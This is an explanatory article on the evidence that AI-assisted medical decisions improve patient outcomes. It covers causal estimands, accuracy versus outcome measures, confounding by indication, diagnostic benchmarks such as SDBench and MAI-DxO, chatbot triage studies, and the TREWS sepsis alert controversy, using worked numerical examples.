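# Evidence that AI-assisted medical decisions improve patient outcomes

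## What it means to say that patients do better with AI

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and gives clinicians a prediction, finding or recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to warn nurses that someone on a ward is getting worse, to mark suspicious areas on scans, and to suggest diagnoses or treatments. Developers have usually judged such software by how often its output is right, but patients care whether they live longer, recover sooner or suffer fewer complications when their clinicians have it. Studies of these outcomes range from comparisons of old hospital records to trials with thousands of patients, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

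Suppose a hospital switches on an AI alert for ward patients whose condition is getting worse. In the three months before, 50 of 1,000 patients died within 30 days of admission. In the three months after, 40 of 1,000 did. The hospital reports a fifth fewer deaths and credits the alert. Even if its figures are correct, the alert caused the drop only if some patients in the second group survived who would have died had the same hospital, with the same staff in the same months, left the software off. A milder flu season could also have caused the drop, as could a new hospice that took in people who would previously have died on the wards.

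### The outcome nobody sees

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a patient as the difference between the patient's outcome under that treatment and under an alternative. For the alert, let Y₁ be 1 if the patient would die within 30 days on a ward with the alert, and 0 if the patient would survive. Y₀ is the same for a ward without it. The effect of the alert on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀, which is −1 if the alert saves the patient, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it causes the patient's death, for example by drawing the nurse away to a false alarm. Because a patient goes through an admission only once, on one kind of ward, researchers can observe Y₁ or Y₀ but never both, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

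In everyday life, people get around the problem by assuming that nothing else would have changed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on credits the switch, because the room was dark a second earlier and nothing else has changed. That assumption is much less safe with sick people, since a patient with pneumonia may recover or collapse within hours on exactly the same care. Medicine mostly relies on Holland's other solution, the average effect over a group, E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], where E is the average over all the patients in question. Some patients supply information about the first term and different patients about the second. As a result, even a very good study can show that the alert saved about ten people in a thousand but not which ten.

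This applies to software as much as to drugs. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that changes what clinicians do is an intervention on the patient, so its effect on outcomes is a causal question. They also argue that the usual accuracy scores, which developers calculate on stored records, don't answer that question.

### Writing the question out in full

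The claim "deaths fell with the alert" doesn't specify whose deaths, by when, or compared with what. The estimand is the exact effect a study aims to measure, with these details specified. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the estimator, which is the statistical method, and the estimate, which is the resulting number.

Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, recommend specifying an estimand by writing the protocol of a randomised trial, a study in which chance decides who receives the AI-assisted care. They recommend this even for studies of existing records, where nobody will run the trial. For the ward alert the protocol might go like this:

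| Part | Ward alert |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults admitted to a general ward, except those receiving only end-of-life care |
| Strategy A | The software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Above a set threshold it messages the nurse, who examines the patient within 30 minutes and calls a doctor. The doctor decides whether to treat, send for the intensive care team or do nothing. |
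| Strategy B | Nurses check vital signs on the usual schedule and call a doctor when worried. The software runs in silent mode, recording its scores and showing them to nobody. |
| Assignment | Chance assigns each ward to A or B, and patients get their ward's strategy |
| Outcome | Death from any cause |
| Follow-up | From admission to the ward until death or day 30 |
| Contrast | The difference in 30-day risk of death if all eligible patients were on wards assigned to A rather than B, whether or not staff followed the strategy |

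Follow-up starts at admission because patients under strategy B never receive a first alert that could mark the start. The outcome is death rather than transfer to intensive care, which could be misleading. A ward might have few transfers because many of its patients died before they could be transferred. Hernán and colleagues call a death that prevents the outcome in this way a competing event, and want the estimand to specify how to handle it.

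The last row describes the effect of assignment. If nurses dismiss half the messages unread, this effect shrinks, and people often call the result biased. Hernán and colleagues reject that word because the result still correctly measures the effect of switching the alert on at that hospital, unread messages included. A hospital that plans to retrain its nurses may care more about the per-protocol effect, which is the difference if everyone had followed the strategy. A common mistake is to estimate it by excluding patients whose alerts were ignored and comparing the rest. Nurses do not ignore alerts at random, so the remaining patients differ from the original group. A proper estimate requires extra assumptions and a strategy detailed enough to show who departed from it. Under strategy A, for example, a doctor who examines the patient and decides to do nothing has followed the protocol, but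 a nurse who misses the alert because of a flat phone battery has not.

The two groups of statisticians disagree about procedure. Kahan and colleagues follow an international guideline for drug trials, which lists events that may occur after treatment starts, such as a patient moving to a ward without the alert, and chooses a rule for handling each. Hernán and colleagues think the treatment strategy should be specified first, because nobody can tell whether the move departs from it until it states what the patient's care should include. Both approaches can lead to the same estimand. For software, specifying the strategy first seems more useful because it requires writing down what staff should do when the alert goes off.

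### What the study tests

Strategy A mostly specifies what nurses and doctors do and how quickly, and only one sentence of it describes the model. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera et al., 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, stresses that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. A hospital with an intensive care team on call all night and one without could install the same model at the same threshold and get different results, both correct. The effect also depends on the care patients would otherwise receive. Where nurses already check every patient hourly, an alert can add less. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as information about one configuration, not about AI in general. That configuration includes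 the version of the model, which the vendor may update the following month.

### From output to outcome

A score on a screen does nothing to a patient's body. Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, worked out for medical tests how a result reaches the patient: clinicians weigh it with other evidence, settle on a diagnosis, choose a treatment and carry it out. The same steps hold for an alert. Here the alert concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

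| Link | On the ward | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The model gives a high score to a patient with early sepsis | Accuracy: cases caught, false alarms |
| Decision | The nurse calls a doctor, who suspects sepsis | Process measures: alerts answered, time to a doctor's review |
| Care | Antibiotics start two hours sooner | Process measures: time to antibiotics |
| Body's response | Lactate, a sign of strained tissues, falls in the blood | Surrogate outcomes: lactate level |
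| Patient outcome | The patient survives and goes home | Deaths, complications, symptoms, recovery |

A process measure records what clinicians did. A surrogate outcome is a measurement that researchers use in place of a patient outcome because they expect it to predict that outcome.

An accurate model can fail to improve patient outcomes at any step between its result and the patient's recovery. It may be right about patients whom the nurses had already spotted. Clinicians may see a correct result and not change the care they give. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe surgeons whose scans showed that certain lung cancer patients would not benefit from an operation. The surgeons still preferred to confirm this by the standard surgical route, so no more patients than before avoided having their chests opened. Care may also change without helping the patient. *Defining the clinical pathway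 in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test with 99% accuracy for a condition that has no effective treatment. A result that is no more accurate than before can still help patients if it arrives sooner.

Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan (2026), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the decision link into algebra. They compare two rules for choosing treatment, one that uses the extra information and one that does not. For every patient who gets the same treatment under both rules, the difference in expected outcome is zero. The whole benefit is therefore

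share of patients whose treatment differs × average gain among those patients.

In the invented hospital, suppose the alert changes care for 100 patients in every 1,000, and that the change cuts their risk of death from 30% to 20%. That prevents ten deaths, and the death rate over all 1,000 patients falls from 5% to 4%. An alert with a far better accuracy score that changed care for nobody would prevent none. (The formula leaves out side effects on other people, such as the patient whose nurse has just run off to answer an alert.)

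Process measures are useful for finding which step failed. If deaths do not fall, a hospital needs to know whether staff ignored the alert or gave antibiotics earlier to no effect. Process measures are weaker as evidence of benefit, because faster antibiotics are evidence for a tool only to the extent that separate evidence links them to survival in the patients the alert identifies. Surrogates have the same weakness. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, recall that clinical trials had focused so heavily on surrogates such as blood concentrations that medicine in the 1990s had to turn back towards outcomes like deaths from heart disease. They see medical AI repeating the mistake with diagnostic and prognostic tasks. Angus and colleagues likewise find that most standards for responsible AI in health care concern safety monitoring or compliance with process measures and do not address whether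 outcomes improve.

### Why two groups differ

Since nobody can see both outcomes for one patient, studies compare groups, and the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the alert. A line of algebra separates the two parts. With the bar read as "among patients who had":

E[Y₁ | alert] − E[Y₀ | no alert] = (E[Y₁ | alert] − E[Y₀ | alert]) + (E[Y₀ | alert] − E[Y₀ | no alert])

The left side is the difference the hospital observed. The first bracket is the effect of the alert on the patients who had it, and the second is the difference there would have been between the groups without the alert. If the milder season alone would have brought deaths down from 50 to 42, the second bracket accounts for eight of the ten fewer deaths and the alert for two. The hospital can't work out this split from its two totals alone.

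Confounding distorts a comparison when some factor affects both who receives AI-assisted care and how patients fare. For example, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more schooling. Confounding by indication occurs when clinicians choose a tool or treatment based on the patient's condition. It can make a useful tool look harmful if doctors consult it mainly for their sickest patients, or make a useless one look good if they skip it for patients too ill to wait.

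Selection bias comes from which patients enter or remain in the analysis. Joshi and colleagues give the example of software that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers can check the software only in patients who also had an echocardiogram, the expensive ultrasound scan that confirms or rules out the disease. Doctors order that scan for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so the disease is more common among them than among everyone with an electrocardiogram, and a positive result from the software is more likely to be correct in this group.

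Randomisation means letting chance decide who gets which strategy. Age, severity and everything the hospital never recorded then cannot systematically influence which group a patient joins, so the second bracket is zero apart from luck. Selection bias can return if patients later drop out of the records. If none do, Hernán and colleagues note, an intention-to-treat analysis gives a valid estimate of the effect of assignment under essentially no assumptions. This analysis compares patients by the group they were assigned to, whether or not the AI was actually used.

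### The size of an effect

Suppose the hospital had assigned patients to alert wards at random and seen the same results: 40 deaths among 1,000 patients with the alert and 50 among 1,000 without. The risks are 4% and 5%, so the absolute risk reduction is one percentage point, or one fewer death for every 100 patients. The relative risk is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, a relative reduction of 20%. Headlines tend to give the relative reduction, which means little without the starting risk. On a ward where only 5 patients in 1,000 die without the alert, the same 20% reduction would prevent one death per 1,000 patients instead of ten.

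Many studies report an odds ratio instead, because the standard regression method for yes-or-no outcomes produces one. Odds are deaths divided by survivors, here 40 ÷ 960 and 50 ÷ 950, and their ratio is 0.79. This is close to the relative risk of 0.80 only because death is uncommon in these groups. With 400 and 500 deaths per 1,000, the relative risk would still be 0.80 but the odds ratio would be 0.67, and a reader who mistook it for a relative risk would think the risk of death was a third lower when it was a fifth lower.

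Chance could still explain the difference between 4% and 5%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would capture the true value 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from a death rate 2.8 percentage points lower to one 0.8 points higher, and the interval for the relative risk runs from 0.53 to 1.20. The data are therefore consistent with an alert that nearly halves deaths or one that raises them by a fifth. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same risks, the interval for the difference would run from 1.6 to 0.4 points lower.

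Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn that trials of tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments, and Zhang's formula shows why. Among the 100 patients whose care changed, the risk of death fell by ten points, and a trial of only such patients would need about 290 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Averaged over everyone on the ward, the drop is one point, and the trial needs about 6,700 per group. A larger sample doesn't reduce confounding, though. If the flu season explains most of the drop, a hospital with ten times the admissions will get the same misleading estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

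## Accuracy tests and simulated cases

Developers usually test the software's output first because they can do so with stored records, without involving patients. They collect cases with a known answer, called the reference standard, and count how often the software gives that answer. The reference standard may be a biopsy result, a code in the patient's chart or the shared opinion of several experts, and some of these are much more reliable than others, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*.

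Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a serious condition. An AI flags 140 of them and 490 of the 9,800 patients without the condition. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it flags, is 70%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag, is 95%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 140 ÷ 630, or 22%. Its overall accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 94.5%, but software that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

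Many models produce a risk score instead of a yes or no, and the hospital picks the score at which an alert goes off. The usual summary of such a model's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% go on to have the event.

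When the reference standard is expert opinion, researchers report agreement with the experts, but some of that agreement can occur by chance. Two radiologists who each call a random 10% of scans abnormal will agree on 82% of scans. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two radiologists actually agree on 91% of scans, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Even a kappa of 1 doesn't prove that software is correct, because software that always agrees with a panel of experts repeats the panel's mistakes.

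### Diagnosing a patient on paper

Sensitivity and specificity measure accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also answer open questions, such as what is wrong with a patient, and researchers mostly test this ability on written cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in October 2026 alongside a paper in *Science*, reported a very wide gap between such a system and physicians.

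Older tests tended to give the model a tidy summary that included all the results. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper, that such tests risk overstating what a model can do, since a doctor has to work out what to ask and which medical tests to order. In their own test, SDBench, a physician or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, must get all other information by asking questions and ordering medical tests, and has one attempt at a final diagnosis.

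Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases only what the diagnostician asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, because in pilot runs the reply "not available" had signaled to participants that they were on the wrong track. A language model acting as judge then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the true one. A score of 4 or 5, meaning that treatment would hardly differ, counts as correct. The researchers had physicians check both models. The physicians questioned eight of the 508 gatekeeper replies they reviewed and found none that gave the diagnosis away. Agreement between the judge and physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones.

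Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who confer after each new finding. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The others argue against the leading diagnosis, object to expensive tests that add little, and check the reasoning for errors. A Chinese column on the *Science* paper, DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls and bleeding gums. The language model GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disorders and settled on a vague mixture of causes. The panel noticed that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

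| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| 325 more typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the physicians were at a disadvantage. They were mostly generalists working alone, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not test specialist teams. A generalist who saw one of the journal's cases in a hospital would call a specialist. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the AI still led by 33 points.

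Published cases and their answers may also have been in the model's training data. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases in their 2025 version partly to check for this. The emergency cases come from restricted hospital records, so memorisation is less of a worry. But according to the benchmark's online guide, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, they resemble discharge summaries, whose writers already know the diagnosis and which findings led to it.

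Most of the skill seems to come from the underlying model, since GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases alone and 83.2% with the panel. The panel had a larger effect on test costs, cutting the estimate per case from $8,409 to $5,430. Physicians with references spent $4,725, and a version of the panel with a budget spent $2,241 and got 80.9% right. These costs are list prices applied to simulated orders. Every case has a disease to find, so the scores are little evidence of how often the system would pursue a diagnosis in a patient who has no disease.

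Harvard researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, the real charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the AI was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, a difference of about nine patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients, instead of the gatekeeper, will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. As described, that study will still measure accuracy and not patient outcomes.

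### When the patient supplies the facts

Members of the public forget details that a simulated case supplies in clear clinical language. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the comparison group.

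The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants had often left out or misstated important facts, and that the models had sometimes given misleading answers, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, 2026). All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. But more medical knowledge would not have closed this gap, because the models could already give the right answer in 19 out of 20 cases. A model that asked better questions might have closed it.

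Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a product that OpenAI had launched for consumers in January. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. In 52% of the cases that called for emergency care, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent. It told simulated patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but judged only 35% of the non-urgent cases correctly.

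Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that one of the variations, which played the symptoms down, shifted the advice towards less urgent care with an odds ratio of 11.7. If an unaltered case had a 10% chance of such advice, that odds ratio would raise the chance to about 57%. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that it keeps updating the model. The first point is partly fair because real users can answer follow-up questions, but the results of Bean and colleagues suggest that they can also make the advice worse. Ranji concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that a language model's accuracy depends heavily on the information it receives. In the triage study, the advice improved when the case included vital signs or laboratory results,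 which few people have at home.

### From a correct answer to a prevented death

Even when the AI's answer is right and reaches a clinician, patients may benefit little. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 200 have a serious condition. Clinicians on their own find 140 and miss 60. The AI also finds 140, but only 30 of them are among the 60 the clinicians missed. Clinicians act on 20 of these 30 flags and dismiss the other ten as false alarms. Earlier treatment cuts the risk of death for those 20 patients from 20% to 15%, so the AI averts 20 × 0.05 = 1 death.

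An AI that flagged exactly the 140 patients whom clinicians had already found would have the same sensitivity and specificity but avert no deaths. One that flagged all 60 missed patients and 80 of the others would also have a sensitivity of 70%, and would avert two deaths if clinicians again acted on two-thirds of the flags. An accuracy study can't distinguish these three products unless it records which patients clinicians would have found without the AI.

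The 490 false alarms count against the one death prevented. If each takes a nurse ten minutes, they take about 80 hours in total. If just one of them leads to a death, perhaps from an unnecessary procedure or a drug reaction, the benefit is gone. The AI also fails to flag 30 of the patients whom clinicians find on their own. If the lack of an alert reassures clinicians and they overlook 20 of these patients, that also cancels the benefit.

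McKinney and colleagues recommend a method called decision curve analysis for weighing such costs when an output leads directly to an action. It calculates

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p),

where n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which a doctor would investigate. A doctor with a p of 10% accepts nine needless investigations for each case found. Counting only the 30 new cases, the AI then scores 30 − 490 ÷ 9, or about −24 per 10,000 patients, and the hospital would be better off without it. For a more dangerous disease a doctor might set p at 5% and accept 19 needless investigations, and the score becomes 30 − 490 ÷ 19, or about +4.

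The number of deaths averted is the product of four factors: the number of patients clinicians miss, the share of those patients the AI flags, the share of those flags clinicians act on, and the drop in the risk of death from earlier treatment. The table shows the effect of changing each factor one at a time.

| Change | Missed patients treated earlier | Deaths averted per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 |
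| Clinicians act on all 30 flags | 30 | 1.5 |
| The AI flags all 60 missed patients | 40 | 2 |
| Both of these | 60 | 3 |
| Earlier treatment cuts the risk from 20% to 5% | 20 | 3 |
| The condition is five times as common | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 patients have the condition, clinicians miss 300, the AI flags 240, clinicians act on 200, and treatment cuts the risk from 30% to 20% | 200 | 20 |

Making the AI perfect raises the number of deaths prevented from one to two. The last row reaches 20, although no single factor improves more than fivefold, because the improvements multiply. AI is therefore most likely to save many lives where a dangerous condition is common, clinicians often miss it, and a few hours' delay matters. Sepsis on an understaffed ward might be one example.

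The same arithmetic helps explain why so many developers test only accuracy. If a trial counted only deaths from this condition, it would need about five million patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the one death averted in the first row, and about 84,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting the effect in the last row.

### Treatment hidden in the records

Many hospital models predict an event, such as death within 30 days, rather than detect an existing disease. They learn from the records of patients who were being treated, and the treatment can distort what they learn. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. A model learned from the records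 that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors considered asthma dangerous in pneumonia patients and tended to send those who had it straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the model would have treated these patients at home.

The usual accuracy test would have missed the problem. Developers check a model on records they held back from training, and patients with asthma died less often in those records too. The prediction was correct for patients treated in intensive care, but the hospital wanted to know how patients would do at home.

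Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call such errors causal blind spots in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. When developers ignore past treatment, as in the pneumonia model, their model estimates the risk under whatever care patients happened to receive. British GPs use one such model, QRISK3, to help decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years, but its developers ignored that some people in the data started taking statins during those years. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar people took statins, and then go without them because of that score.

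Including the treatment in the model doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a model from New Zealand, has blood pressure medication among its inputs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it estimates a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. If her doctor changes that input to "no medication", the estimate falls to 11%, which would suggest that the medication raises her risk. The more likely explanation is confounding by indication, since people on the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out.

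Some developers instead use only patients who had the treatment, or only those who did not. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models using only patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Yet the stated main aim of 11 of these studies was to help decide whether to start ECMO.

Some researchers recommend that a model meant to guide treatment estimate each patient's risk both with and without the treatment. To do this, developers have to account for confounding, as they would in a study of the treatment itself.

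### Predictions that change what they predict

Once doctors start using a model, its predictions can affect the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. In a hypothetical example, 100 frail and 100 sturdier patients have severe pneumonia. With full treatment, 60 of the frail patients and 30 of the others die, and a model trained on such patients predicts these risks exactly. Doctors see a 60% risk of death as nearly hopeless and stop offering frail patients a ventilator, so 80 of them die instead of 60. The model's AUC, which measures how well it separates patients who die from those who survive, rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because frailty is now more strongly linked to death.

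Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out mathematically when this can happen. Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in the example, since the model predicted 60 deaths among the frail and 80 occurred. But the researchers also show that good calibration does not prove that a model is useful. If a model's predictions match what happens both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed outcomes, so it has been useless for making decisions.

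For the same reason, a useful alert can look worse than it is. Suppose an alert flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients. Without any response, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would collapse, so the alert's sensitivity is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, and its positive predictive value is 40%. If nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 40 collapses, sensitivity falls to 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, and positive predictive value falls to 20%. An auditor who saw only these figures might recommend switching off an alert that had helped prevent 20 collapses. The same figures could also arise if nurses had prevented nothing and the ward had begun admitting patients whose risk the model predicted poorly.

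Retraining can make matters worse. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a prediction paradox, in which using predictions to guide treatment changes practice and so may invalidate the predictions. If a vendor retrains an alert on records made after launch, the new version will rate a falling blood pressure as less dangerous, even though the danger has dropped only because nurses now respond to the alert. It may then fail to alert them. A hospital can avoid this problem when measuring accuracy by running the model in silent mode before launch, with its alerts hidden from staff. After launch, it needs a comparable group of patients whose alerts nobody saw.

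## Comparing patients by whether clinicians used the AI

Few hospitals hide the AI's alerts for a comparison group of patients. Many evaluations instead use hospital records of which alerts clinicians answered, and how quickly, to compare patients whose clinicians used the AI with patients whose clinicians did not. But a patient's condition affects which alerts clinicians answer.

### Obvious cases and hard cases

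Suppose a sepsis alert has no effect on any patient's outcome. Some patients have obvious sepsis, with a fever, a racing heart and a known infection, and 10% of them die. Others have unclear signs, so doctors take longer to diagnose them, and 20% die. Clinicians respond promptly to most alerts for obvious cases, because they already suspected sepsis, and late to most of the others.

| | Prompt response: patients | Prompt response: deaths | Late response: patients | Late response: deaths |
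|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases (10% die) | 700 | 70 | 300 | 30 |
| Unclear cases (20% die) | 300 | 60 | 700 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 1,000 | 170 (17%) |

Mortality is 24% lower with a prompt response, although the alert prevented no deaths. Death rates are identical within each row, so a researcher who knew which cases had been obvious could compare similar cases and find no difference. But hospital records rarely show how obvious a case looked to the doctor at the time.

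Now suppose a tool really does cut every patient's risk of death by 20%, but doctors consult it mostly when a case is hard.

| | Tool consulted: patients | Tool consulted: expected deaths | Not consulted: patients | Not consulted: expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases (10% die without the tool) | 700 | 56 | 300 | 30 |
| Easy cases (2% die without the tool) | 300 | 4.8 | 700 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 60.8 (6.1%) | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) |

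Patients whose doctors consulted the tool died 38% more often than patients whose doctors did not. The tool saved about 15 of the 76 patients in the first group who would have died without it, but a hospital that compared only the two groups' death rates might withdraw it.

Confounding by indication can bias the result in either direction, so no rule of thumb, such as halving the reported benefit, can correct for it. This problem arises in studying any tool that clinicians may use or ignore, including the AI that radiologists in a large German breast-screening study could choose to switch on.

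### The TREWS sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, led to an open dispute about comparing patients by whether clinicians used the AI. According to Scientific American, Suchi Saria's laboratory began work on the algorithm in 2015, and she later founded a company, Bayesian Health, to develop it further. The software monitors vital signs, laboratory results and notes in the patient's electronic record. When it raises an alert, a doctor or other prescriber can open it, see which findings contributed, and enter whether they think the patient has sepsis.

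Roy Adams, Saria and others published the outcome study in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Of the 590,736 patients TREWS had monitored at five hospitals, the researchers analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. For the other 2,657, clinicians dismissed the alert, never answered it or confirmed it later.

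After adjustment for how ill the patients were and other differences, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These reductions correspond to mortality of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

All 6,877 patients had the alert, so the study compares two responses to TREWS, not care with and without it. Even without confounding, it would show only that flagged patients with sepsis do better when a clinician quickly agrees with the software. A hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS needs to know whether fewer of its patients would die if it used the software.

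These two questions can have different answers. Any harm from false alarms or false reassurance would fall on patients outside the analysis. But if an alert prompted a nurse to watch a patient more closely before any doctor had confirmed it, the comparison group would benefit too, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

The answer would also depend on what the hospital used before. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of 20 clinicians, describes a community hospital that had a simpler, rule-based sepsis alert before it adopted TREWS.

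The developers found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis if the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, which is the pattern in the first table above.

### An alert that goes off by coin flip

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, argued that prompt confirmation might simply identify patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. To show how misleading that could be, they invented an alert that contained no information and applied it to old records from emergency departments in San Diego and Atlanta. No clinician ever saw it. The simulation worked like this:

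1. From the moment a patient arrives, flip a fair coin repeatedly. The alert goes off at the first head.
2. Check whether the record at that moment contains a lactate result above 1 mmol/L. Assign a random 60% of the patients who have one to the "study arm", which stands for patients whose clinicians responded promptly.
3. Assign everyone else to the "control arm", including all patients with no lactate result.
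4. Among patients with sepsis whose first antibiotic came after the alert and within 24 hours of it, compare the two arms.

| | San Diego: study arm | San Diego: control arm | Atlanta: study arm | Atlanta: control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

In San Diego, the meaningless alert appeared to cut deaths by almost half. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a patient who already had a result at the time of the coin flip probably had a doctor who was already investigating sepsis. These patients got antibiotics sooner and died less often.

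After Nemati and colleagues made the usual adjustments for age, other illnesses, lactate level and two measures of severity, the odds of death in the control arm were still 2.21 times as high in San Diego and 1.6 times as high in Atlanta. The difference disappeared only when they adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate test. The TREWS study had adjusted for abnormal lactate levels but not for whether patients were tested.

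The critics also pointed out that the study gave no data on the patients whom TREWS flagged wrongly or missed. They had a commercial interest of their own, because Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a University of California San Diego startup that commercialises clinical prediction software.

### The developers' reply

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, replied that the simulation was circular. Its result depends on clinicians responding mainly to patients who already have a lactate result, and the critics offered no evidence that clinicians behave this way. They thought clinicians would be very unlikely to use a random alert at all. They said the simulation showed only that patients do better when doctors recognise sepsis early, which was already known.

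They also went back to their data and counted the patients whose doctors had ordered tests or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert.

| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture, a test for infection | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The critics were right that the two groups differed, but the gap was much smaller than in the simulation. Every patient in the simulation's study arm had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L, while in San Diego at most about 16% of the control arm did. When Adams and colleagues also adjusted for these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was, the relative reduction in mortality fell from 18.7% to 15.2% (interval 6.3% to 23.7%), and the absolute reduction fell from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

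They treated the drop as minor because the old and new confidence intervals mostly overlap. But both estimates come from the same patients, so the intervals would overlap whether or not confounding remained. The size of the drop is more informative, since adjusting for a few rough markers of suspicion removed about a fifth of the apparent benefit.

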